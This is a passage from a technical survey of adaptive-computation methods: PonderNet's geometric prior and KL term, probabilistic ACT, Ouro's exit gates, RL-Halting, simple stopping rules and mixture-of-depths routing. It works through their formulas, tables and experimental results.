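| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.303 | 0.02303 |

Banino and colleagues used a β of 0.01 in all their experiments, so the penalty for computation is small. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for testing visual reasoning, includes a PonderNet-style looped transformer with the same β and a $\lambda_p$ of 0.05, so each step adds about 0.0005 to the loss.

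The entropy reward can outweigh the price. The next table gives the full divergence for a $\lambda_p$ of 0.1 and five ways of stopping.

| Stopping behaviour | Expected steps | Price of steps | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always after step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Always after step 3 | 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 2.51 |
| Always after step 10 | 10 | 0.95 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Geometric spread with a mean of 3 | 3 | 0.21 | 1.91 | 0.60 |
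| Geometric spread with a mean of 10 | 10 | 0.95 | 3.25 | 0 |

Among networks that always stop at the same step, the one that stops earliest has the smallest penalty. A network whose halting distribution matches the prior has no penalty, although it takes ten steps on average. If the halting distribution is geometric with a mean below ten, the KL term decreases as the mean rises towards ten. The statement about not minimising steps is therefore right about the term as a whole, but it obscures the penalty on steps that the term contains. Banino and colleagues themselves list, among the term's benefits, an incentive not to ponder for longer than the prior.

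With a uniform prior, as in Ouro, the divergence becomes $\ln N - H(p)$, which has no term for the expected number of steps, so it no longer penalizes taking more of them.

With a cap on the number of steps, a geometric prior can penalize stopping early more than running to the end. Rescaling the truncated prior to sum to one changes only the constant in the divergence, but assigning the leftover probability to the last step lowers the penalty for halting there. *PALBERT* (Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2022) took the second approach in adapting PonderNet to ALBERT, a language model that applies one transformer layer 12 times. Its $\lambda_p$ of 0.1 gives the twelfth layer 31% of the prior probability and the first layer 10%. A model that always runs all 12 layers therefore has a divergence of 1.16 nats, while one that always stops after the first has a divergence of 2.30 nats.

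### How strong the prior is

For given losses after each step, the stopping distribution that minimises PonderNet's loss is

$$p_n \;\propto\; q(n)\,e^{-L_n/\beta}.$$

If β is 1 and the loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer, this is Bayes' rule with stopping steps as the hypotheses. Balagansky and Gavrilov point out that PonderNet's objective is a form of variational inference, a standard method that approximates Bayes' rule by optimisation. The halting unit has to predict this distribution over stopping steps from the input alone, because it is not given the right answer.

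A β of 0.01 raises the probability of the right answer to the hundredth power, which leaves the prior with very little influence. Suppose an input has prediction losses of 0.500, 0.470 and 0.465 after three, four and five steps, and consider only those steps. With a $\lambda_p$ of 0.1 and a β of 1, their shares of the halting probability are 36%, 34% and 30%, close to the prior. With a β of 0.01, the shares are 2%, 39% and 58%, because the fifth step lowers the loss by 0.005 and the penalty for taking it is only about 0.001. Banino and colleagues see an advantage over ACT in the fact that the KL term and cross-entropy share a unit, which gives β a natural value of 1, but their own experiments used values far from 1.

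### Probabilistic ACT

Figurnov and colleagues put a prior on the number of steps in 2017, four years before PonderNet. Their model multiplies conditional stopping probabilities as PonderNet does, and its prior is a truncated geometric distribution, proportional to $e^{-\tau n}$. This corresponds to $\lambda_p = 1-e^{-\tau}$, so $\tau$ equals the per-step penalty $|\ln(1-\lambda_p)|$ in the decomposition above. They chose the geometric form to match ACT's linear penalty.

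Their objective has no entropy reward. Apart from a constant, training minimises

$$\sum_n p_n L_n + \tau\,\mathbb{E}[n],$$

which is a plain price per step. The best solution puts all the probability on the step with the lowest sum of prediction loss and price. Statisticians call this maximum a posteriori inference, because it looks for the single most probable value instead of a distribution. Figurnov and colleagues considered adding the entropy term and decided against it. They wanted one definite number of steps when the network runs, and a network that learns to spread its stops would behave differently once it had to choose one.

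They tested the model on image classifiers, with a separate halting decision for every position in each of three blocks of layers. The smaller classifier had 1,344 such decisions, each with five possible outcomes, so computing the loss for every combination was impossible. With REINFORCE, the variance of the gradient was about a hundred times higher than with their own method, and accuracy fell once there were more than 84 decisions. Their method replaces each yes-or-no decision during training with a random number between 0 and 1 that usually falls near one of the ends. The output is then a weighted average, as in ACT, but a single step usually has most of the weight.

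On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, probabilistic ACT matched ACT's accuracy for a given amount of arithmetic. More usefully, Figurnov and colleagues could replace its random draws with a fixed rule, stopping at the first step with a stopping probability above 0.5, with very little change in the results. The same rule lowered the accuracy of networks trained with ACT by at least 5%. Probabilistic ACT thus produced a definite stop for each position, which PonderNet's entropy reward discourages.

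### Parity and extrapolation

Banino and colleagues first tested PonderNet on Graves's parity task. Of the 64 entries in each input, a random number were 1 or −1 and the rest 0. They used a recurrent network with 128 hidden units and a limit of 20 steps. They tried ten values of $\lambda_p$ for PonderNet and 20 values of τ for ACT, with ten runs each.

PonderNet solved the task at every $\lambda_p$ tested except 0.9. ACT solved it at only a few values of τ, and its results at those values varied widely between runs. Part of PonderNet's robustness comes from the narrower range of penalties its priors produce. Moving $\lambda_p$ from 0.1 to 0.8 raises the weighted penalty per step from 0.001 to 0.016, while the positive values of τ ranged from 0.0002 to 0.02. The experiment also kept β fixed at 0.01, so it shows that PonderNet tolerates different priors at that weight but doesn't test its sensitivity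 to β. Fojo and colleagues, using a different training set-up, had solved parity with ACT at three of the four values of τ they tried.

With a $\lambda_p$ of 0.1, the prior has a mean of ten steps, but the networks settled at about three. Banino and colleagues attribute this efficiency to a natural form of Occam's razor. The KL term alone cannot explain it. If every prediction from the third step onwards were equally good, the best stopping distribution would be the prior restricted to those steps, and with the limit of 20 its average would be about nine steps or more. Either the later predictions were slightly worse, or training did not reach the best distribution. With a β of 0.01, the loss on later predictions would need to be only a few hundredths of a nat higher to concentrate the stops on the third step.

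The penalty doesn't explain the failure at 0.9 either. Two extra steps add about 0.046 to the loss, while solving parity removes 0.693, the cross-entropy of guessing. More likely, the network never learned to use the later steps. A prior with a $\lambda_p$ of 0.9 puts only 1% of its probability on the third step and beyond, and a network whose halting distribution matches the prior gives the predictions from those steps only 1% of the weight in training.

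To test extrapolation, Banino and colleagues used inputs with 96 entries, training the networks on examples with 1 to 48 non-zero entries and testing them on examples with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and took about five steps, while ACT performed at chance. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a halting unit can extend a computation beyond what training required. However, the test does not isolate the cause, because the extrapolation results include no network with a fixed number of repeats. Fojo and colleagues had shown that such a network learns ordinary parity faster than ACT does.

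### Question answering and inference

Banino and colleagues replaced ACT with PonderNet in the Universal Transformer and tested it on bAbI, the 20 question-answering tasks that Dehghani and colleagues had used for the original model. They trained on all the tasks together, with 10,000 examples per task. The average error fell from 0.29% to 0.15%, but the reported spreads are ±1.4 and ±0.9 points, so the results are indistinguishable. They also report that PonderNet took 1,658 steps to solve the 20 tasks and the Universal Transformer took 10,161, but they don't specify how they counted steps. If the counts are comparable, PonderNet reduced computation without a measurable change in accuracy.

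The last test in PonderNet was paired associative inference, which requires a model to connect two separate facts. The model's memory holds pairs of images, such as A with B and B with C. Given A, it must choose C over a distractor, although A and C never appear together. The memory holds sixteen such chains, and the distractor is the corresponding image from another chain.

| Question | Universal Transformer | MEMO | PonderNet |
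|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, stored as a pair | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| B to C, stored as a pair | 98.3% | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| A to C, by inference | 85.6% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

MEMO is an earlier network designed for this task. PonderNet does about as well as the Universal Transformer on stored pairs and much better where the answer requires inference, as one would expect if it used extra steps well. However, PonderNet also had an added memory here, and the figures for the other two models come from an earlier paper, so the difference may not be due to halting. The PonderNet figures average three runs, and those for inference varied by 3.8 points.

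### The cost of a random stop

Drawing the stopping step at random can make the network stop too early. If an input needs five steps and the halting unit gives each of the first four a stopping probability of 0.1, the network stops too early 34% of the time. Balagansky and Gavrilov measured the effect with ALBERT on English-language classification tasks. They compared random stopping with averaging the predictions of all steps and with a fixed rule that stops once the accumulated stopping probability passes 0.5. The table gives mean scores over five runs.

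| Model and exit rule | Sentiment | Entailment | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, all 12 layers | 92.7 | 77.0 | 57.0 |
| PonderNet, random stop | 91.1 | 73.5 | 50.8 |
| PonderNet, average over all steps | 92.3 | 76.8 | 55.9 |
| PonderNet, accumulated probability above 0.5 | 92.2 | 77.3 | 55.7 |

The random stop lowers the score on all three tasks, by over six points on grammaticality, and the fixed rule recovers most of the loss. The average also recovers most of it, but requires running every layer and so saves no computation. With a larger halting unit that sees the two most recent states, Balagansky and Gavrilov reached an average of 84.2 over eight tasks, compared with 84.0 for ordinary ALBERT and 81.2 for PonderNet with a random stop. An ALBERT model with a fixed depth of nine layers scored 83.4, so it kept most of the accuracy with three-quarters of the layers and no halting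 unit.

### Stopping probabilities as training weights

The stopping probabilities also determine how much training each step gets. A step with a probability of 0.01 contributes only one hundredth of its loss, so its prediction gets little training and may stay poor. Training then tends to lower that step's probability further, so a small early advantage for another step can grow. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* that this feedback may explain the instability they found in a PonderNet-style looped transformer.

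They trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. To measure the quality of the predictions separately from the choice of when to stop, they counted an answer as correct if it was right after any of the steps they examined. The PonderNet-style model reached 29.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points between runs, while looped models that always trained with 20 steps reached 34.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Despite an entropy reward with a weight of 0.01, the PonderNet-style model often learned to stop at nearly the same step every time. The method's success at extrapolating parity therefore did not carry over to addition, but this experiment did not test the geometric prior, because an entropy reward alone does not penalize extra steps.

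In the same study, a method that samples one stopping step per example and trains only that step's prediction reached 45.0%, with a deviation of 2.7. It adjusts the stopping probabilities with REINFORCE. Kuo and colleagues do not present it as a way to save computation, and training always runs all 20 steps.

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* separates the two roles of the stopping probabilities more directly. The task was arithmetic modulo 23 with up to ten operations, and the model applied four layers up to six times. One version learned its stopping probabilities with PonderNet's loss and a geometric prior with a $\lambda_p$ of 0.3. Another had no halting unit during training and used the prior's probabilities as fixed weights on the six losses. In a representative pair, the version with fixed weights solved every test expression after six steps. With an exit rule that stops when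 the best answer's score is far enough above the second best, it still solved them all in an average of 1.26 steps. The version with a learned halting unit, at a β of 0.1, solved 75.4% in an average of 1.59 steps.

Running it for all six steps raised this only to 76.1%, so the main problem was worse predictions, not early stopping. Using the best β for each kind of halting unit narrowed the gap but did not close it. Over three runs, the simplest halting unit needed an average of 2.80 steps to reach 95% accuracy and never reached 98%, while the fixed weights needed 1.38 steps for 95% and 1.55 for 99%.

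A further experiment shows that the halting unit could learn a good exit rule. The experimenters froze the network that had been trained with fixed weights and trained a new halting unit on it with PonderNet's loss. This unit stopped early with almost no drop in accuracy. On the frozen network from joint training, a new unit did no better than the old one.

The choice of prior mattered even without a halting unit. Among the fixed geometric weights, a $\lambda_p$ of 0.3 worked best. At higher values, up to 0.7, most of the weight fell on the first step, the later steps got worse, and extra computation no longer helped. This supports the explanation of PonderNet's failure on parity at 0.9, since a prior that favours early stopping can leave the later steps untrained even when the penalty per step is negligible.

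## Exit gates in looped language models

Ouro applies PonderNet's stopping probabilities and per-step loss to language models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes the exit gate as a single linear layer followed by a sigmoid, which turns a token's state after each step into a conditional stopping probability. The fourth and last step gets the probability left over after step three.

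When the model runs, Ouro stops processing a token once its accumulated stopping probability reaches a threshold q, the kind of fixed rule that Balagansky and Gavrilov had tried with ALBERT. If the gate returns 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 after the first three steps, the stopping probabilities for the four steps are 0.10, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.22, and the running totals are 0.10, 0.46, 0.78 and 1. The token stops after step two at a threshold of 0.4, after step three at 0.5, and after step four at 0.9. The user can set q after training, and a lower value means less computation.

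### A first stage with no price on steps

In the first stage, the gate and the language model train together. The loss for one token is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t\,\ell_t \;-\; \beta\,H(p),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the cross-entropy of the prediction after step t, $p_t$ is the probability of stopping there and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping distribution.

Without the entropy term, the gate puts nearly all its probability on the last step, because later steps usually predict a little better. Zhu and colleagues add that this collapse reinforces itself. As late steps gain probability, they receive more of the training signal, their losses fall further, and the gate gives them still more probability. Zhu and colleagues first trained the model with eight steps and an entropy weight β of 0.1. After spikes in the loss, they cut the number of steps to four and β to 0.05, partly to weaken the entropy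 term's pull towards the uniform distribution.

Neither part of this loss penalizes extra steps. With a uniform prior, PonderNet's formula makes the best stopping distribution proportional to $e^{-\ell_t/\beta}$. The table applies this formula to two invented tokens, with $\beta = 0.05$.

| Token | Loss after steps 1 to 4 | Best stopping probabilities | Expected steps | Stop at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
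| Hard | 2.30, 2.10, 2.05, 2.04 | 0.3%, 14%, 39%, 47% | 3.3 | after step 3 |
| Easy | 0.10 after every step | 25% each | 2.5 | after step 2 |

A second step doesn't improve the prediction for the easy token, but the best gate still gives it 2.5 expected steps. The first step gets the largest share of the exit probability only if later steps make the prediction worse. The gate can still rank tokens by difficulty, but how much computation this saves depends on the exit threshold.

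Zhu and colleagues chose the uniform prior so that only difficulty would determine when the model exits. They compared it with nine geometric priors on a 776-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens with up to four steps. The uniform prior gave the lowest training loss, and the gap widened as the geometric prior favoured early stopping more strongly. Part of that gap may be automatic, since a gate that favours early steps gives more weight to their worse predictions. Zhu and colleagues also report better accuracy with the uniform prior at the same average number of steps, which is stronger evidence in its favour.

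The arithmetic task in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* gave a different result. Models trained with fixed uniform weights needed an average of 2.19 steps to reach 95% accuracy, while those trained with fixed geometric weights needed 1.38. A jointly trained linear gate also needed more steps to reach 95% with the uniform prior (4.49) than with the geometric prior (2.80), but it reached 98% only with the uniform prior. Favouring early steps can therefore produce good predictions sooner but lower the best accuracy the model can reach. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the task needs the later steps.

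### Training the gate on measured gains

The second stage freezes the language model and trains only the gate. For every token, it measures how much step t lowered the prediction loss compared with the step before, and turns that gain into a target for the probability of continuing:

$$I_t = \max(0,\ \ell_{t-1}-\ell_t), \qquad w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big).$$

The gate's loss at step t is the cross-entropy between $w_t$ and its own probability of continuing. A gain of 0.05 nats gives a target of 0.90, and a gain of 0.005 gives 0.50. The threshold of 0.005 is the closest thing in Ouro to a per-step penalty, but because the language model's parameters no longer change, it can only affect when the model exits and cannot train the model to reach a good prediction in fewer steps.

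Two details of the formula weaken the signal. The gain is never negative, so with these constants the target cannot fall below 0.44, although Zhu and colleagues describe targets near 0 as the instruction to stop. When a token has stopped improving, the gate is therefore trained towards a stopping probability of only 56% per step. Two such steps bring the cumulative stopping probability to 81%, so early exits remain possible at moderate thresholds. The target also uses the gain from the step just taken, so the gate learns to recognise that improvement has stalled, which is a good guide only if the next step would add little as well. The first step has no target because there is no earlier step to compare it with, and its stopping probability depends on parameters that the gate learns at the later steps.

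Zhu and colleagues tested the gates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The gate trained in both stages had the highest accuracy at every average number of steps they compared. At an average of 2.5 steps, it scored 66%, compared with about 64% for the gate trained only in the first stage. They also tried an untrained rule that stops when a token's hidden state changes by less than a set amount between steps. At averages of two to three steps, this rule came within one or two percentage points of the fully trained gate.

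With depth fixed, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 41.2% after one step, 60.4% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four. Giving a random half of the questions two steps and the other half three would therefore yield about 63.6% at the same average of 2.5 steps. The first-stage gate hardly improves on this random split, although Zhu and colleagues describe its lead over fixed depths as substantial. Most of the benefit on this benchmark came from the second stage.

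In both stages, every token still goes through all four steps, and the gate only determines which step's prediction is used. Skipping steps can put the model in conditions that did not occur in training. Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, found this when they applied Ouro's gate to looped versions of Mamba, a type of language model that carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using self-attention. Choosing which step's output to use improved accuracy over a fixed depth but saved no computation. When they skipped the remaining steps, a stopped token no longer updated the running state for those steps, so later tokens used a state with gaps in it and predictions became much worse. Further training with such gaps largely fixed the problem, and the model then ran about half of the steps.

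### A penalty during pretraining

*AdaPonderLM* (2026) also gives a language model a gate at every step, but adds a ponder penalty, with a weight of 0.1, while the model is still learning. Models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, trained from scratch on 26 billion tokens, used about 3.8 times the computation of a single pass, compared with four times at full depth. Two larger models, made by further training an earlier recurrent model, PonderLM, used 3.7 and 3.8 times. The gates stopped computation earlier on easier tokens, but saved only 5% to 8% overall.

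Prediction quality held up with this modest reduction in computation. The 410-million-parameter *AdaPonderLM* model had a perplexity of 9.87, compared with 9.78 for a model of the same size that used the full fourfold computation on added pause tokens. At 70 million parameters, *AdaPonderLM* did better than the pause-token model, with 14.32 against 16.27. The two methods differ in much more than the penalty, so this comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect. The modest reduction does show that a model pretrained with a penalty on steps can still use almost all of them.

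### Learning to stop by trial and error

RL-Halting, by Kuo and colleagues, samples one stopping step per example, trains only that step's prediction, and adjusts the gate with REINFORCE. A small entropy reward keeps some variety in the sampled steps.

On binary addition with inputs longer than those in training, it was steadier and more accurate than a PonderNet-style loss when a correct answer after any step counted. The next table also uses longer inputs, but scores the answer each model gives when its own stopping rule ends the computation. The alternative trains with a random number of steps within five of the input length, and in testing the number of steps equals the input length.

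| Task | RL-Halting | Random steps around the input length |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Nested brackets | 93.2% | 85.4% |
| Listing the distinct symbols in a sequence | 77.5% | 68.8% |
| Copying a sequence | 41.3% | 54.4% |

A model can stop steadily without extrapolating well. RL-Halting won on three tasks but lost clearly on copying, where its results varied little between runs, so training reliably found a poor solution.

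The instability of the PonderNet-style model probably comes from the same feedback as the collapse in Ouro. The loss weights each step's gradient by the probability of stopping there, so the steps to which the gate already gives high probability get most of the training. The arithmetic experiments in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* show that this can undermine even a sensible gate. The learned gates stopped later on longer expressions, but the intermediate predictions were less accurate than with fixed weights.

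Training on a single sampled step does not by itself remove this bias. If the gate picks step t with probability $p_t$, the average gradient over many draws is the same weighted sum. In practice, the PonderNet-style gate's distribution often narrowed to nearly one step, while RL-Halting's stayed spread over a range that moved upwards with the number of digits, so neighbouring steps kept receiving some training.

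Another experiment by Kuo and colleagues supports the idea that this spread matters. They trained a model on the average loss of all steps within five of the input length, with no gate and no random draws. The standard deviation on addition fell to 3.9 points, compared with 5.9 for random draws from the same range and 9.9 for training at exactly the input length. RL-Halting also blocks the gradient of its gate's loss from reaching the repeated block. The usual PonderNet loss lets the gradient pass from the gate into the network, which may be a second source of instability.

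### Gates against simpler stopping rules

If the gate harms training, a designer could leave it out and stop the loop when further steps appear unnecessary. A confidence rule stops the loop when the most likely answer has a high enough probability, or is far enough ahead of the second most likely. A convergence rule stops it when the hidden state or the predicted probabilities barely change from one step to the next. Both rules need only a threshold, which the designer can choose using a small set of examples.

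*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* compared such rules with the gates of the two released Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The researchers left the models unchanged and used separate validation data to choose the best simple rule for each benchmark and the thresholds. The table gives the results for the smaller model on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gate: accuracy | Gate: average steps | Simple rule: accuracy | Simple rule: average steps |
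|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.6% | 3.75 | 67.3% | 3.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 82.9% | 2.72 | 83.2% | 2.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.8% | 2.65 | 59.5% | 3.12 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.8% | 3.13 | 41.6% | 2.95 |
| HellaSwag | 72.8% | 3.94 | 72.9% | 3.13 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.7% | 3.43 | 74.9% | 3.93 |

Across both models, the simple rule was more accurate and used fewer steps in three of the 12 comparisons. The gate did better on both counts in two, and in one more it matched the rule's accuracy with fewer steps. In the other six, the more accurate method used more steps. Many of the accuracy differences are a few tenths of a point and come from single runs, so neither method looks better overall. The simple rules had an advantage because the best of several was used for each benchmark, and which one was best varied. The gate's dedicated training stage evidently did not give it a consistent lead.

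The same work also raises doubts about the second stage. On frozen arithmetic models, a new gate trained with PonderNet's loss gave a better balance of accuracy and steps than one trained on measured gains, which tended to stop later for no benefit. On MMLU, however, Zhu and colleagues had found that training on gains improved on the original gate. The arithmetic models were far smaller and their task has clear right answers, so neither result shows which target is better in general.

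### When the selection rule decides the winner

Comparisons like these use one threshold for each method, and how that threshold is chosen can determine the result. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, tested this on the smaller Ouro model, with one stopping decision per question. The study compared Ouro's gate, seven untrained rules and a new trained probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether the current answer will stay the same through the remaining steps. The probe's inputs include the gate's running total. Pagadala fixed the analysis in advance, chose the thresholds on development data and ran the main comparison once on a sealed test set.

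Pagadala used two rules to choose a threshold. The first picked the threshold that saved the most steps while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy on the development data, compared with running all four steps. The second also required the upper end of a statistical estimate of that loss to stay within one point. The table gives the average share of steps saved on three test benchmarks, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag.

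| Selection rule | Ouro's gate | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss of at most one point | 35.9% | 33.7% |
| Upper estimate of the loss also at most one point | 18.6% | 23.9% |

The gate saved more steps under the first rule, and the probe saved more under the second. The 95% confidence interval for each difference excludes zero. However, five of the six settings selected by the first rule lost more than a point of accuracy on the test data, so that rule's ranking compares methods that mostly failed the requirement. On OpenBookQA, for example, the gate saved 40% of the steps but lost 1.57 points. Under the second, stricter rule, all the measured losses stayed within a point, but the probe lost an average of 0.39 points, compared with 0.08 for the gate. Some of the probe's extra saving came from using more of the permitted loss.

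Pagadala did not demonstrate an advantage for the probe over an untrained rule that stops when the KL divergence between the answer probabilities of two successive steps falls below a threshold, but does not claim that the two are equivalent. The KL rule saved 23.8% under the stricter selection rule. It also saved five points more than Ouro's gate.

That result is weaker evidence against trained gates than it seems. The KL rule was identified as the strongest of the seven untrained rules using the test data, and the other six saved between 14.9% and 17.9%, all less than the gate. In an earlier analysis on held-out parts of the development data, the KL rule saved 20.7% and the gate 20.4%. A designer who picked an untrained rule without seeing the test results could easily have chosen one that did worse than the gate.

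The gate also stopped later than the probe on unfamiliar questions. Pagadala tested one setting per method on two benchmarks not used to choose it. On Social IQa, which tests reasoning about social situations, the probe stopped after two steps on 1,785 of 1,930 questions and lost 3.26 points of accuracy, while the gate lost no accuracy but saved only 2.8% of the steps. On PIQA, which covers everyday physical problems, the probe saved 30.8% of the steps and lost 0.71 points, and the gate saved 12.6% and lost 0.11. The published comparison on these benchmarks leaves out the KL rule, so it is uncertain how early that rule would stop on new tasks.

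On multiple-choice questions, a trained gate is not reliably better than stopping when predictions settle, and no single simple rule is reliably better than the gate. All the savings Pagadala reports are estimates from complete four-step runs, because Ouro's released code computes every step before choosing an output.

When generating text, models may be able to stop earlier than either approach now allows. The gate was trained for token-by-token prediction, whereas these tests use it once per question. Pagadala cites Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), who studied text generation in eight looped models. In most of the models, the large majority of tokens already had their final top prediction after the first step, and Ouro's gate stopped several steps after the prediction had settled. A convergence rule would also waste some computation, because it must run two steps before it can compare them.

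## Mixture-of-depths: a fixed quota instead of a price

Mixture-of-depths fixes the total computation for a text before training begins, whereas with an exit gate the exact amount is unknown until the model has run. Raposo and colleagues designed it for transformers without loops, in which every block has its own parameters. It lets most tokens skip some of the blocks. A token that skips one block can still enter later ones, whereas a token that exits early gets no further processing.

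### Scores, selection and the gradient

Each block that restricts its input has a router, which consists of a single list of weights w. The router multiplies these weights with the numbers $x_i$ that represent token i and adds up the results, which gives the token a score, $r_i = w^\top x_i$. The block accepts the k tokens with the highest scores in the sequence and runs self-attention and the MLP on those tokens only. It then multiplies each result by the token's score and adds it to what the token brought in:

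$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i + r_i\, f_i(\text{accepted tokens}) & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest,}\\ x_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here f is self-attention followed by the MLP. Accepted tokens cannot attend to a skipped token in that block, so a routing decision affects later predictions as well as the token's own.

Like the step count in ACT, the selection itself has no useful gradient, but the multiplication by the score supplies one. For an accepted token,

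$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i'}\cdot f_i .$$

Training raises a token's score if a little more of the block's output would lower the loss, and lowers the score if it would raise the loss. A token whose score falls may eventually drop out of the top k. Skipped tokens provide no such signal because the block never computed an output for them. ACT similarly gets no signal about steps that the network did not run. In mixture-of-depths, the missing signal matters less than it might because all tokens share the router's weights, so updates from accepted tokens also shift the scores of similar skipped ones.

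Raposo and colleagues considered sending each token down the path with its highest router score, as many routed models do. Too many tokens may then take the same path, so designers usually add a balancing loss to prevent this. Selecting the highest-scoring tokens for each block instead fills the quota exactly. It also fixes the size of every array in the computation, which suits current hardware.

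### The arithmetic of a quota

In a model with 24 blocks where every second block processes only 12.5% of the tokens, each token passes through the 12 unrestricted blocks and, on average, 12 × 0.125 = 1.5 of the others. That makes an average of 13.5 blocks per token, or 56.25% of the full 24.

The computation for attention shrinks faster, because attention compares tokens in pairs. With 256 of 2,048 tokens, a restricted block makes 256² = 65,536 comparisons, about 1.6% of the 2,048² (about 4.2 million) in an unrestricted block. Over all 24 blocks, the model still makes about 51% of the usual comparisons, nearly all of them in the unrestricted blocks.

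The quota fixes the total computation and the average number of blocks each token passes through, but not how the routed blocks are distributed among tokens. If all 12 routers picked the same 256 tokens, those tokens would pass through 24 blocks and the rest through 12. If the routers' 3,072 places were spread as evenly as possible, half the tokens would pass through 13 blocks and the other half through 14.

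### A selection that depends on later tokens

Suppose a block accepts the two highest-scoring tokens out of four, and the scores are 0.4, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. It accepts the second and third. If the text had ended after two tokens, the block would have accepted the first as well. The ranking is easy to compute during training, when the whole text is available, but a model generating text has to decide about each token before the later ones exist.

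Raposo and colleagues tested two remedies. The first adds an auxiliary loss that pushes the sigmoid of the score above 0.5 for accepted tokens and below 0.5 for skipped ones. When the model generates text, a token enters the block if this sigmoid exceeds 0.5. The loss worsened the language-modelling objective by about 0.2% to 0.3%. The second trains a small separate network to predict whether a token will make the top k, and blocks its gradient from reaching the rest of the model. This leaves the language-modelling objective unchanged and hardly affects speed.

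The prediction task proved easy, with an accuracy of 97% to 99% early in training, although always predicting "skip" would be right 87.5% of the time at a capacity of 12.5%. At that capacity, an error rate of 3% over all tokens also equals about a quarter of the number of tokens the block can process. Even so, switching from ranking to prediction reduced performance only slightly on 500 million tokens of held-out text.

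### Results at equal compute

The main experiments fix the total training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. Within a given budget, a larger model has to train on less text, and the loss is lowest at an intermediate size. Raposo and colleagues found this best size with and without routing for budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸, 2 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, using models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters. Mixture-of-depths improved the final training objective by up to 1.5%.

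The best routed models used as many operations per pass as the best standard models but had more parameters, so the computation saved by routing had gone into a bigger network. Adding depth worked better than adding width. Smaller routed models ran faster but lost the gain in quality. At the lowest training budget, a routed model with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best standard model, which was the same size, and completed each training step 60% to 66% faster. Total training time was about the same because both models had the same compute budget and the faster one took more steps.

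Performance improved gradually as the capacity fell from 95% to 12.5% of the tokens and got worse below that. Performance also depended on leaving every other block unrestricted. When random numbers replaced the router's scores, the model did drastically worse than both the standard transformer and the model with learned routing. The choice of tokens therefore matters a great deal, although this control does not show that the router picks the tokens that benefit most from processing.

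*X-MoD* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with budgets up to two and a half times Raposo's largest. It also included a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The table gives the validation loss. Active size is the average number of parameters a token passes through.

| Active size | Budget in FLOPs | Standard transformer | Mixture-of-depths | Reduction | Mixture-of-experts |
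|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 million | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.773 | 2.692 | 2.9% | 2.564 |
| 936 million | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.635 | 2.570 | 2.5% | 2.445 |
| 1.65 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.531 | 2.502 | 1.1% | 2.367 |

Mixture-of-depths outperforms the standard transformer at every size, though by less at the largest, and is clearly worse than mixture-of-experts. The standard model matches the routed one in active size but is not necessarily the best size for the budget, so it is easier to beat than Raposo's. The routed model has 49 layers to the standard model's 28, and about 60% more parameters. At the middle size, it trained about 12% faster per token but needed 47 gigabytes of memory per processor instead of 32. Dong and colleagues describe the original router score as scaling only the MLP's contribution, whereas Raposo's formula scales the output of the whole block, so their mixture-of-depths baseline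 may differ slightly from the original.

They mainly criticize the alternation of full and restricted layers. In each pair of layers, an average token uses 1 + 1/8 layers' worth of parameters, so the ratio of total to active parameters is 2 / 1.125, or about 1.78. The ratio stays below 2 however small the quota is. The mixture-of-experts models in the table have ratios of 4 to 6, and extra parameters tend to lower the loss even when each token uses only a few of them.

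Putting many restricted layers between two full ones could get round this limit, but successive routers then keep picking the same tokens. In a test with 16 restricted layers in a row, neighbouring layers shared 81% of the tokens that either accepted, and the loss was 2.657, worse than the standard model's 2.635. Dong and colleagues corrected this by lowering a token's score each time a layer accepts it and removing the deduction at the next full layer. This cut the overlap to 15% and the loss to 2.476. With this and other changes, models of 161 and 298 layers slightly outperformed mixture-of-experts models of roughly similar total size. They also used about half as many operations per token, so they trained on nearly twice as much text with the same total computation, which probably explains part of their lead.

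### Quota and price

Mixture-of-depths is trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and, at most, an auxiliary loss for the scores. Neither penalizes steps, so training doesn't directly reward a solution that needs fewer of them. The network also can't lower its loss by processing fewer tokens, because k tokens enter the block whatever the router does.

A quota still implies a price. Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price. Let $g_i$ be the amount by which processing token i would lower the loss, and assume for simplicity that these gains do not depend on one another. Let $z_i$ be 1 for an accepted token and 0 for a skipped one. The best use of the quota solves

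$$\max_{z}\ \sum_i g_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i = k .$$

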